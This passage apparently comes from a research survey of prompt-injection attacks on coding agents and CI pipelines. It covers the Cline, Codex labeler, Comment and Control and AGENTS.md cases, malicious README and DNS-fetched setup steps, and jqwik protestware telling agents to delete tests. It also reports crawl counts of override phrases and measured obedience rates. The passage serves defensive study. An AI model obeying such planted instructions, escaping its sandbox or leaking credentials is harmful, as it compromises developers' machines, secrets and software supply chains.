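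The best available figure is about 4,000 downloads, but the number of affected machines is unknown and could be lower or higher. An automated build may fetch the same package many times, and security scanners download new releases to inspect them. A company can also download a package once and distribute it internally to many computers. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which suggests that the package reached real users. Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database.

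The advisory's severity rating is "low", which is reasonable for an unwanted but harmless installation. The same token could have published something much worse.

### Repairs to the cache and the publishing token

Cline closed the first boundary by removing the issue workflow, but also lost the agent. Khan had suggested the milder fix of letting the agent read files and use a few necessary GitHub commands, but not run arbitrary commands or edit anything. A stranger's issue title could still have misled the agent, but the agent would have had far fewer ways to act on it.

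The cache was a problem for many projects besides Cline. Until June 2026, every GitHub workflow could write to the cache, including workflows that respond to comments from strangers. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) describes the new rule, which applies across GitHub. If someone other than a collaborator can trigger a workflow that uses the main branch's shared cache, that workflow can now read the cache but not write to it. Workflows that start on a schedule or after an accepted code change can still write to it.

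This repair does not depend on anyone recognising a malicious instruction, and it applies whether the attacker took control of the runner by misleading an agent or by exploiting an ordinary programming error. But an agent that falls for an injection can still misuse any other permissions its workflow has.

Cline replaced its stored npm publishing token with OpenID Connect (OIDC), which lets the npm registry accept releases from a particular GitHub workflow after checking the workflow's identity. The workflow receives a short-lived credential for each run, so there is no permanent token to steal or forget to revoke. But an attacker who can make the workflow run altered code may not need to steal a permanent token, because the registry accepts releases from that workflow.

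### The Codex issue labeler

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) describes a possible attack of this sort on OpenAI's Codex repository. Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, examined a workflow in which the Codex agent read new issues and suggested labels. Depi's scanning product had flagged the workflow, and some Depi customers assumed the warning was a false alarm. As at Cline, any GitHub user could start the agent, and the text of the issue went directly into its prompt.

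Worty and Madder write that the flaw let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline" for OpenAI's official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, separates what Depi demonstrated from what it projected. In its own test environment, Depi got the agent to run commands and then escaped the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. It then extracted two GitHub tokens from the memory of the program that manages the runner. Keeping the tokens out of the agent's own environment did not protect them once the sandbox failed.

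The remaining steps of the attack were hypothetical. An attacker would have used the tokens to plant altered files in the cache used by a build with greater permissions, and then created a fake release. When a maintainer deleted the fake release, a prepared workflow would have started with permission to publish through OIDC. Depi did not publish a malicious version of Codex, and there is no evidence that anyone else did.

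Antipov gives two reasons to doubt that the full route would have worked against OpenAI's set-up. First, OpenAI's public configuration ran the agent in a read-only sandbox, whereas Depi tested its escape in a mode that let the agent write to its workspace. Second, GitHub's new cache rule was an obstacle from June, so the cache stage depended on the workflow's exact permissions. Worty and Madder say only that a real attacker "could have" carried out the final step. Their report is good evidence that an issue could mislead the agent and that the sandbox had a hole in at least one mode, but weaker evidence that a stranger could have poisoned a Codex release. Depi also sells a product, as do most of the firms behind the tracker reports.

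OpenAI replaced the agent with a single call to a language model that has no tools for running commands. The agent had access to a command line while reading issue text, but it never needed one to sort issues into categories. A planted instruction might still produce a wrong label, which a maintainer can correct. Codex users did not need to install a fix. OpenAI initially paid Depi $1,000, and a final assessment was still pending in mid-November.

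### Comment and Control

Seven months before Depi's report, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, that the same weakness existed in several vendors' tools. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the affected products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

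The attacker writes an instruction in the title of a proposed code change, in an issue or in a comment. The instruction can also be in a hidden HTML comment, as in the Azure DevOps case, according to BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*. An agent reads it during its normal work and reveals the project's credentials. These can appear in a comment or a code commit, according to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*. In a post reproduced by ThreatCluster, Guan stresses that the whole exchange can take place on GitHub. The attack's name, "Comment and Control", is a pun on "command and control", the term for a server from which an attacker directs compromised computers. Here the attacker needs no such server, so a firewall that blocks unfamiliar websites would not stop the leak. In Levi's GitLost test, the data similarly leaked through a comment that the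 agent had permission to post.

Anthropic's tool for reviewing proposed changes for security flaws inserted the title of the change into the prompt without sanitizing it. The tool also gave Claude unrestricted tool access and let it inherit the environment variables of the program that launched it, where workflows often keep secrets. Restricting this access is much easier than preventing injection through the title, because the launching program can pass on only the variables a review needs and allow only read-only tools. Both measures would limit the damage even if every injected title still fooled the model.

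Each of these injections takes one inbound step. The comment that reveals a secret is a leak rather than an output hop, because nobody treats it as trusted input. An output hop would follow only if the attacker used the stolen credential to change the project's code or publish a release.

### An output hop through ordinary code

An agent can also pass on an attacker's influence through the work it was asked to do. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, an earlier post, Khan describes misleading GitHub Copilot into adding a security flaw to a project's build pipeline. The attacker files a seemingly legitimate feature request, and a maintainer assigns it to Copilot. Copilot's code contains the flaw, which the attacker can then trigger from their own account. No credential has to leak during the agent's run, and the harmful output is the kind of code change the maintainer expected.

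The boundary in this case was the assignment, which lent the request the maintainer's authority. Khan found that the maintainer could not see the malicious instructions then, even by fetching the raw text through GitHub's API. Khan lists among the causes a gap between checking and use, in which something can change after a person approves it and before a program acts on it. The bicycle shop's linked page had the same weakness. To close the gap, the agent would have to work from exactly the text the maintainer saw when assigning the request. A separate review of any change to the pipeline would give a second chance to catch the flaw.

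### The vendors' own reference workflows

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented findings about Anthropic, Google and OpenAI running their own agents in their own repositories, with the default settings that they shipped to everyone else. These findings are harder to blame on a careless customer than the Cline case, where the maintainers might have avoided trouble by configuring their agent more carefully. Novee's Elad Meged traced how one stage of a workflow could treat material as safe after an attacker had influenced it, and then pass it to a stage with more authority, as SecurityBrief describes. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) summarises the results and the vendors' responses.

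| Agent | Where untrusted text gained power | What it could lead to | Vendor's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An issue could steer commands on a runner that held secrets | Running code; theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Several patches during the disclosure process |
| Gemini CLI | Restrictions on commands and on the agent's environment failed | Credential theft, and from there a possible release compromise | New trust rules for runs with no person present |
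| Codex | One stage could write an instruction file that later stages read | Control of the agent across several stages | Separate stages; documentation now treats the file as untrusted |

The Codex finding is the clearest example of an output hop among the three, and concerns a different weakness from the one Depi reported in November. AGENTS.md holds a project's standing instructions for coding agents. An agent that had read a malicious issue could write to this file, and the agent in the next stage would then read the attacker's words as project policy. The text was laundered without leaving the workflow, because the file did not record which stage had written it or what that stage had read. Separating the stages removes the shared file as a route. Documenting the file as untrusted helps only developers who read the documentation and change their workflows.

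Anthropic's series of patches shows how hard it is to restrict an agent one command at a time. SC Media reports that after the first flaw, Novee found another that let an attacker steal data by hiding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Each repair has to cover what the agent may run, what it may read and where it may send data, and a gap in any of these can leave the agent open to attack. Google gave the Gemini CLI problem 10.0, the highest possible score on the standard severity scale.

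Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* reports another attack through Google's agent. Pillar's researchers used an injection in a public GitHub issue to gain Editor access to a Google Cloud project, a role that can change most of the project's contents. They combined a faulty list of permitted tools with a leaked file of OIDC credentials. Cline adopted OIDC to replace its stored npm token. A short lifetime makes a stolen credential less useful, but an agent on the same runner may be able to read the credential while it still works. Keeping the agent and the credential on separate runners is safer.

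Underhill says Novee demonstrated software supply chain compromise, but the accounts of the individual flaws describe it as a possible result of stolen credentials. Neither Underhill nor SC Media names a release that Novee altered. Cline's is the only case here in which an unauthorised package reached users.

The vendors' repairs will also reach their customers unevenly. Underhill reports that organisations with multi-stage workflows like OpenAI's may still be exposed, since OpenAI made its changes to its own repository and documentation. Google's new trust rules are a breaking change, so some existing set-ups will stop working until their maintainers adjust them, but this also keeps maintainers from unknowingly relying on an old assumption. GitHub's cache rule took effect across its service without any action by maintainers, though a small number of workflows can no longer save files to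 the shared cache.

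## Case reports from READMEs, package documentation and dependency bots

When a developer asks an agent to install a project, the agent has to follow the README, the file that introduces the project and explains how to set it up. This gives whoever wrote the README some of the developer's authority, just as a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe gives some authority to the recipe's author. An agent that sorts issues, by contrast, can treat them all as information without obeying any of them.

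The limits of that authority are unclear. A request to set up a project plausibly covers running its installer and downloading the packages it needs. It may not cover a download from an unfamiliar server, or a step that the agent learns about only from an error message. But legitimate projects also use outside download addresses. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that a search of public code found over 10,000 lists of required packages with a separate download address for PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. An agent that refused every outside address would fail at many ordinary installations.

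### Which setup instructions agents question

Bagmar and Saraf planted faults in the setup files of realistic Python projects, then asked coding agents to install each project and check that it worked. They tested nine combinations of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and handles approvals. A run counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the fault before installing the package. These totals cover all nine combinations:

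| Planted fault | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| Plausible variant of a real package name | 217 of 270 |
| Untrusted package source at an outside web address | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted package source hidden in the list of requirements | 25 of 90 |
| Untrusted package source on the local machine | 17 of 90 |
| Package version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 |
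| Package suggested only by an error message | 90 of 90 |

The agents were much better at noticing a wrong name than a wrong source. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this reflects training data, since security advisories often mention misspelled names, while companies routinely add their own package sources for legitimate reasons.

Detection depended on the harness as much as on the model. With an identical repository, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local source in all 10 runs through Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better through Copilot, catching the outside web address in all 10 runs, compared with none of 10 through Claude Code.

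Many of the failures occurred even though the model knew enough to recognize the problem. In one test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local source in every run. When the user then casually asked for a security review, it identified the problem every time. The setup request seems to have led the model to treat the README's choices as already approved.

The agents did consistently refuse the package suggested in the error message, noting in their transcripts that it was in neither the README nor the project's list of requirements. They treated the project's files as authoritative, but not the output of its programs.

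### 0DIN's repository without a payload

An attacker can get around that limit by naming the same step in the documentation and the error message. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this on 25 June for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme. Their repository's setup notes included an initialisation step, and the software would not run until someone completed it. When asked to get the project working, Claude Code installed the software, tried to use it, got an error message naming the initialisation step, and ran that step.

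That step started a script that fetched a text record from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of website addresses, and ran the record's contents as a command. The researchers controlled the record and used it to take over the machine with the developer's permissions, which would have exposed any passwords and access keys stored there. The developer saw two routine progress messages.

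Each part looked ordinary alone. A code scanner would find a DNS lookup, and a network monitor would record a computer looking up a name. To the agent, the command was a documented setup step. An attacker could also change the DNS record at any time without editing the repository.

The harmful command went straight from the DNS record to the command line without passing through the model. The last step was therefore not a link hop, and a filter on the text the agent reads would have had nothing to inspect. Untrusted hop depth would also miss it.

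In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the agents rejected the error message because the project's files did not support it. In the 0DIN case the files did support it, but the attacker had written both, so the match was not independent evidence that the message was legitimate. The 0DIN step also ran a program already in the repository instead of installing a new package. Either difference could explain why Claude Code complied, but nobody appears to have tested them separately.

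The harmful command was stored outside the repository, but the repository's script existed to run whatever a stranger's record contained. A reviewer could object to that without seeing the record, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. They call the line that runs the record's contents "the whole trick". A person who followed the setup notes by hand would also have lost control of the machine, but the agent followed them quickly, without the pause in which a person might have opened the script.

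The researchers recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including scripts and whatever those scripts fetch. This would help a developer who is watching, but it would help much less when the agent approves its own commands. The demonstration gives no success rate, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* mentions neither a reply from Anthropic nor an attack on a real developer.

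### Following a README without being asked to

In a test described in the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, researchers altered a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up locations. They added a script that launched a harmful program and a README passage that recommended the script as a security check. When a user asked Claude Code and Codex for security testing, the agents inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it, although the user had not asked them to run anything the project recommended.

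The test used Claude Code's "auto-mode" and Codex's "auto-review", in which a classifier decides whether a command needs a person's approval. The README passage was ordinary advice to contributors, and the agents followed it because it seemed relevant to their task. The user had delegated the review to the agent, which then chose one of its tools based on advice from the project it was reviewing. The institute warns that an agent checking dependency updates for malware could be vulnerable to the same attack.

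### Honest documentation with an unclaimed destination

Honestly written documentation can still mislead an agent. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt, which describes their products for language models. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up examined 8,265 of these files from defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. In 120 of them, each on a different site, the researchers found references to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 install commands that pointed to unowned code.

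The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one. A few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and start-ups. The packages recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

This is better evidence of exposure than a laboratory demonstration, because the researchers did not choose the agents, the settings or the tasks. But it is not a prompt injection in the usual sense, since no attacker wrote any of the text, and a search for planted instructions would find nothing wrong. A company published an install command in good faith, and whoever registered the missing name gained the authority that customers' agents had given the company. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude,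 Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* suggests that companies clean up their documentation, because agents are unlikely to stop treating it as instructions soon.

Criminals have also published misleading READMEs. Island's *AgentBaiting* describes a real malware campaign that used fake add-ons for AI agents. In Island's own tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT each found malicious repositories while searching for a new tool, without a link from the user. An agent could then pass the attacker's installation instructions to its user as a recommendation (an output hop), and the user might trust them more from the agent than from an unknown repository.

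### From release notes to a reviewing agent

Most software depends on packages that other people maintain. Dependabot, which is part of GitHub, and Renovate, a similar bot, check for new versions of these packages and open pull requests to adopt them. In an example from *Update from Hell* (2026), Dependabot proposed updating a project's glob package from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The bot edited the files that list the project's dependencies and left any other changes to people.

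A dependency bot usually copies a package's release notes into the description of its pull request to help a reviewer decide whether to merge it. Through this copy hop, an outside maintainer's text enters the project's review queue under a familiar bot's name. If the project has a reviewing agent, the agent reads the text there. The description normally names the package the notes came from, so their origin is only partly hidden. But a rule that checks only who opened the pull request would treat all of the text as the bot's. If the agent then opens the full changelog, it adds a link hop.

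An attacker who can write a package's release notes can often publish its code as well, so they might not need to mislead an agent. Misleading text could still help them, because a scanner that checks the new version for harmful code may ignore prose, and a reviewing agent may have permissions that the package's code never gets, such as the right to approve changes.

Security reports about dependency bots also describe forged commits and faulty identity checks, which can do harm without any agent reading upstream text.

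### Forged commits in Dependabot's name

Between 8 and 11 July 2023, attackers added malicious code to hundreds of GitHub repositories in commits that appeared to come from Dependabot. According to Checkmarx's *Surprise*, they had stolen access tokens from the repositories' owners and set the commits' author to the bot's name. The code stole the projects' secrets and the passwords that visitors typed into web forms. Dependabot played no part in the attack, which relied on the fact that many people do not inspect changes that seem to come from a bot they know.

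The victims were human reviewers, so this was not a prompt injection. Attackers have since used the same disguise to plant files meant for agents. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a malicious commit, made in the name of GitHub's automation account, that added settings and rules files for Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. It reports the same fingerprint in more than 100 repositories. The commit was unsigned, so a project that required signed commits from its bots could have rejected it.

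### Automation that trusts the bot's name

Some projects merge Dependabot's pull requests automatically to avoid the tedium of approving each one. BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* shows how a common form of this automation can merge an outsider's code. The workflow checks whether Dependabot triggered the current run, not who wrote the change. An outsider cannot order Dependabot to act in someone else's repository, but can get it to update a change that began in their own fork. GitHub then records Dependabot as the account behind the latest event, so the check passes.

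BoostSecurity describes Dependabot as a confused deputy. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the bot is legitimate, but an outsider exploits the trust placed in it. The attack doesn't involve a language model. Hugo Vincent documented the technique earlier, and attackers used it in December 2024 against Kong's Ingress Controller, an open-source tool for routing network traffic.

A similar fault can let an outsider start an agent. GMO Flatt Security found that anyone could bypass a permission check in Anthropic's Claude Code action for GitHub by opening an issue through a GitHub app of their own. An app can open issues in any public repository, even one where it isn't installed, so its status as an app is no evidence that the project trusts it.

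### Upstream text: exposure and one failed attempt

There seems to be no public report of an attacker hijacking an agent through release notes that a dependency bot relayed, but there is evidence that agents are exposed to this kind of attack. Snyk's *dependabot-review* (2026), an audit dated 14 May, examined a published skill, a set of instructions that teaches an agent a task. This skill has an agent fetch a package's release notes and use them to decide whether to merge an update. Snyk rated the injection risk as medium. Nine days earlier, it had given the same warning about another skill with the same name. Neither audit describes an attack.

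*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that text in the description of an attacker's pull request could make Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI merge a malicious change without reviewing its code. This suggests that the exposure matters, but it is unknown whether such text would still work after a bot had copied and reformatted it.

The closest real case involved jqwik, a testing library for Java. On 25 May 2026 its maintainer released a version that printed an instruction for coding agents to delete the tests and code that used the library. Control characters erased the line from an interactive terminal but left it in logs, which agents read. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *protestware for coding agents* that a developer noticed the line two days later, after a Dependabot update. The maintainer, who objects to generative AI, called it "openly communicated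 resistance".

Dependabot proposed this version, but agents received the instruction from the output of the project's own tests, not from Dependabot. According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), the release notes did not mention the instruction at first. In the documented run, Claude Code flagged the instruction, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. The AI Now Institute says that other agents did not stop it, but Snyk identifies no project that lost code. The maintainer soon released a version that replaced the instruction with a milder message asking agents not to use the library, and made hiding it optional.

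Nesbitt points out that a provenance check would have found nothing wrong, because the legitimate maintainer wrote the change and released it through the normal build. The maintainer had the right to decide what the library did, but had no authority over other people's files.

A GitHub feature introduced in April 2026 gives agents more reason to read such material. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* says users can assign security alerts to Copilot, Claude or Codex. The agent studies the alert, proposes a fix in a draft pull request and tries to resolve any test failures that the update causes. It has to read test output to resolve those failures, and test output is the channel that the jqwik maintainer used. GitHub tells users always to review the result, and a person still decides whether to merge the draft, but review cannot undo a harmful command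 that the agent ran while preparing it.

### Repairs and their limits

BoostSecurity recommends that automatic merging check the account that opened the pull request rather than the account that triggered the latest event. On 27 January 2026, GitHub removed several commands that users could give Dependabot in comments. This closed one variant of the attack, but the main variant does not need those commands.

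The author check does little to protect an agent that reads release notes, because a genuine Dependabot pull request passes the check even though it contains text written by the upstream maintainer. *GitInject* (2026), which tested injections in live build pipelines, found that filtering by author blocked the tested attacks from outside contributors but also denied those contributors service. Limiting an agent's tools stopped the tested thefts that relied on the command line, but an attacker could still sway the agent's judgement. An agent that could only advise could not merge a bad change itself, but its review might still be wrong, and a person relying on that review could approve the update.

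Projects can also wait before adopting a new version, so that someone else has time to find a problem. A week's delay would have kept projects off the first jqwik release, which a developer exposed within two days. Dependabot calls this waiting period a cooldown, and Renovate and the package manager pnpm have similar settings. Nesbitt (2026), in *One Small Bug*, a satire that links to real advisories, lists ways in which the settings have failed:

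- Dependabot's cooldown reads release dates that an attacker can control.
- Until version 44.79.0, Renovate skipped the wait whenever someone asked it to rebase a pull request.
- Older versions of pnpm ignore the setting without any warning.

Waiting also delays security fixes, and it does not protect against 0DIN's method, because the attacker can change the DNS record long after the waiting period ends.

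Another fix is to review a package's install script whenever it changes, before the script runs. This could have caught the script added to the unauthorised Cline release, but the jqwik release would have passed because its message appeared only when tests ran. Nesbitt notes that scanners look for signs such as install hooks and network calls, and the new jqwik version only printed a line of text.

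Bagmar and Saraf built a related check that intercepts an install command and examines the packages' names, sources and versions before anything runs. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tried, including the outdated versions that every agent had installed. It missed the package from the error message, which every agent had refused. That package exists in the public registry and looks legitimate without its context. They designed the check around these scenarios, so the result does not predict how it would do against new attacks. The check also covers only packages named in an install command or a requirements file, so it would not have examined the script that 0DIN's setup step started.

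## How often injected instructions are found in the wild

In most of the case reports, researchers planted the instructions themselves, so the reports do not show how often other people do it. Several teams searched public web pages and repositories for instructions that others planted. They found thousands on the web, but most came from site owners, who were often trying to disrupt, detect or turn away AI scrapers. Only about 1% were instructions to run a destructive command or reveal a secret. None of the teams measured how often such text reaches an agent through more than one hop.

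### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as ones telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They searched for these phrases in each page and its response headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. A match might come from a tutorial or news article about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, labelling similar ones in groups. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches. The confirmed matches were on 9,676 pages (about 8 per million) and 285 hosts (about 11 per million).

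These figures are a lower bound. The method could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised wording or in images, and Common Crawl contains little material that requires a login. A site can also show an instruction only to visitors it identifies as AI agents, so the archive would hold a harmless version of the page.

The list of phrases also shaped the results. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the texts tried to replace the model's task outright, but a search for override phrases will mostly find overrides. It could easily miss some of the attacks in the case reports, which used ordinary language. The GitLost issue looked like a routine request from a sales executive, and 0DIN's documentation contained only a setup step.

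The team confirmed another 3,312 texts through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. It had searched them for the phrases themselves, so these extra texts do not help to estimate how common such texts are. The combined collection of 15,387 texts shows how much people copy from one another, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the texts and one template appearing on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts.

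### What the planted texts ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the texts by purpose, and the table shows the main groups. One text can belong to several groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Texts | Share of all texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce useless output | 8,469 | 55.0% | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
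| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Override the task for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Improve a reputation or ranking | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Run a disruptive command | 157 | 1.0% | 24 |
| Extract secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The study classes producing useless output as an offensive purpose, but a text with that purpose is not necessarily an attack on an agent's user. Site operators had written 80.6% of the texts in the Common Crawl sample. Many texts are requests for random numbers or a story about an arbitrary subject, which could be jokes or attempts to spoil a scraper's data. The study has no separate category for pranks, and the wording alone often would not show which of the two a text was.

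The attempts to improve a reputation include product promotion, demands for positive reviews and 48 texts that promote a job applicant. At most 170 texts, or 1.1%, are attempts to trigger a disruptive command or extract secrets or a system prompt, and some of those may also be meant to deter scrapers. If every attempt to improve a reputation is also counted as harmful, the share rises to at most 11%.

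The texts most relevant to tickets and issues are those that people posted on someone else's site. In the Common Crawl sample, 220 texts (1.8%) were in comments and other user contributions, on 127 pages. Another 2,124 were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job postings.

Many of the injected texts stay online for a long time. Where the Internet Archive had a copy of an affected page from a year earlier, 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. That comparison covers only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it leaves out texts that had already been removed. But when the team reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had gone.

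### Reports from security companies

Google drew on a larger crawl of 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The crawl focused on static sites, including blogs and forums, and left out social media. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but note that Google did not estimate how common they were. The increase could therefore be a handful of pages or many thousands.

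They make the same point about *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. Using the company's own monitoring data, Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for constructing and hiding injected text. The attackers' aims ranged from nonsense output to unauthorised payments and data destruction.

Unit 42 ranks severity by the attacker's goal, because defenders can rarely see which techniques succeed. A page that tries to trigger a payment therefore ranks as high severity even if no agent ever opens it. The main example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. If this had worked, the approval would have been an output hop, since an advertising platform could have relied on it and shown the scam to the public. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had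 succeeded against a deployed ad checker, so the advertisement supports its description of indirect injection as "actively weaponized" only as a statement about attempts.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint published ten payloads it had found in the wild, including attempts at fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. These examples show that people attempt such attacks, but not how often. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani said that the impact depends on the agent's privileges, so the same text could be harmless in a summariser but dangerous in an agent that can make payments.

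### The 83 hidden commands on GitHub

The security company Radware found 83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and pull requests across 61 repositories. A developer account called rulestack published a post about them on 13 November 2026. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises Radware's findings as The Register reported them on 29 October.

Radware counted 83 issues, pull requests and comments that contained a malicious command, not repositories that an attacker had compromised. Of these, 77 appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September and the other six within the next two minutes. They came from 74 accounts. Many of the accounts had legitimate histories, so Radware thinks those were probably hijacked. It suspects that one person ran the campaign.

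The commands, each in a hidden HTML comment, targeted ordinary build scripts rather than language-model agents. If a workflow pasted the raw text into a shell script, the runner would execute the command, which collected the job's environment variables and tried to send them to the attacker's server.

The campaign exploited shell scripts, so it differs from prompt injection. A maintainer can fix a shell script by passing the outside text to it strictly as data, which is not possible with a language model. People might still confuse the two because Radware discovered the campaign while studying prompt injection on GitHub, and attackers can use hidden comments in both. The faulty workflows also resembled Cline's, which copied an issue title straight into an agent's prompt.

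Radware examined logs from real workflow runs and found evidence in two cases that the attacker's command had run. It could not tell whether the attacker had gained permission to change a repository, altered any code or compromised software further downstream. Two cases out of 83 items would be 2.4%, but this is not a reliable success rate, because other commands may have run without leaving evidence Radware could find. It also doesn't measure how often agents obey injected text.

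The Miasma commits did plant files for coding agents, but the count of affected repositories covers one campaign, not a representative sample of GitHub.

### Why a page-by-page search misses chains

Khodayari and colleagues checked each page separately. If a harmless page linked to one with planted instructions, they could find the second page but would not connect it to the first. If the second page was outside their half of the crawl, they would find neither. An attacker could also split an instruction between two pages so that neither contained a recognisable phrase. Common Crawl preserves links, so researchers could reconstruct some of these paths, but Khodayari and colleagues did not.

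Copy hops are even harder to detect, because a crawl records the page where a text ended up but not the systems it passed through. Web crawlers also cannot reach private trackers, so they would miss text copied from a support email through Zendesk to Jira, for example.

The study did find texts that could start a chain. One site had 1,262 instructions for an agent to send its user to another website. Another 598 texts, on 18 hosts, were honeypots, which are meant to get an agent to contact an outside server or otherwise reveal that it is an AI. Some instructions were in the metadata that social and messaging platforms use to generate link previews. A platform that copied this metadata into a message would create a copy hop, and an agent might then read the instruction without opening the original page. The researchers did not trace what happened after an agent read any of these texts.

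The security companies' web reports have the same limitation. Unit 42 classifies attacks by the attacker's aim and by how the attacker built and hid the text, not by the route to the agent. Google's and Forcepoint's published findings cover text found on web pages and do not establish that it passed through several systems. Radware followed the text one step further by comparing the GitHub posts with logs of the workflows they triggered, but that text went to a script, not an agent.

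### Planted, read and obeyed

Estimating the risk requires three rates: the number of planted texts per page, how often agents read those texts, and how often they obey the ones they read.

An agent reads only the text that its tools return from the pages it opens. Just over half of the 15,387 texts were in response headers, which a tool that returns only the words on a page would discard. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones. Both findings suggest that many planted texts rarely reach an agent.

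However, a few injected pages that rank high in popular searches could reach more agents than thousands of pages that nobody visits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns that manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. An agent that opens such a page from search results makes a link hop through the search engine.

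To estimate how often models follow injected instructions, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code and 0.2% with the full server response. Small models given plain text followed the instruction most often, at 8.0%. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway.

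The researchers suggest that converting a page to plain text removes clues that someone had hidden the instruction, which might have made the model suspicious. But the lower rates for the other formats are not all due to better judgement by the models. The full server response caused errors in 25.8% of runs, largely because it was too long for some models. An instruction in a response header would appear only in the full server response, so some runs with other formats may have tested a page without the instruction.

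As a rough calculation, if an agent summarised a million pages chosen at random from the crawl, about 8 would contain a planted text. At 1.6% obedience, the expected number of obeyed texts is 8 × 0.016, or about 0.13. If an attacker sent ten emails containing instructions to a help desk whose agent reads every ticket, the expected number at the same rate would be 10 × 0.016, or 0.16. Those ten emails would therefore pose slightly more risk than a million random web pages. If each ticket instead linked to a page containing the instructions, and the agent opened half of the links, the expected number would fall to 0.08.

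A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than 1.6% of the time. Most of the injected instructions on the web are crude and static, whereas the researchers in several case reports reworded theirs until they worked. The test also stopped once the model had written a summary, so it did not measure whether a model with tools would go on to act on the instructions.

Better estimates would need evidence from the agents that encounter injected instructions. The researchers who registered unclaimed names from llms.txt files collected some from the machines that installed their packages. Site owners could collect similar evidence with honeypots, because an agent that follows the planted instructions reveals itself. Both methods count only the agents that acted, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many read the text and ignored it.

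## Experiments on agents that follow links

An attack that relies on an agent following a link can fail because the agent never opens the linked document, or because it opens the document but doesn't follow the planted instructions. The help desk estimate above used an illustrative figure of 50% for the share of links an agent opened. Several research teams have run experiments that bear on the real rates. Of those described here, only one varied the number of links between the agent's starting point and the planted text. It used a model that is now nearly two years old, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

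### ReadSecBench

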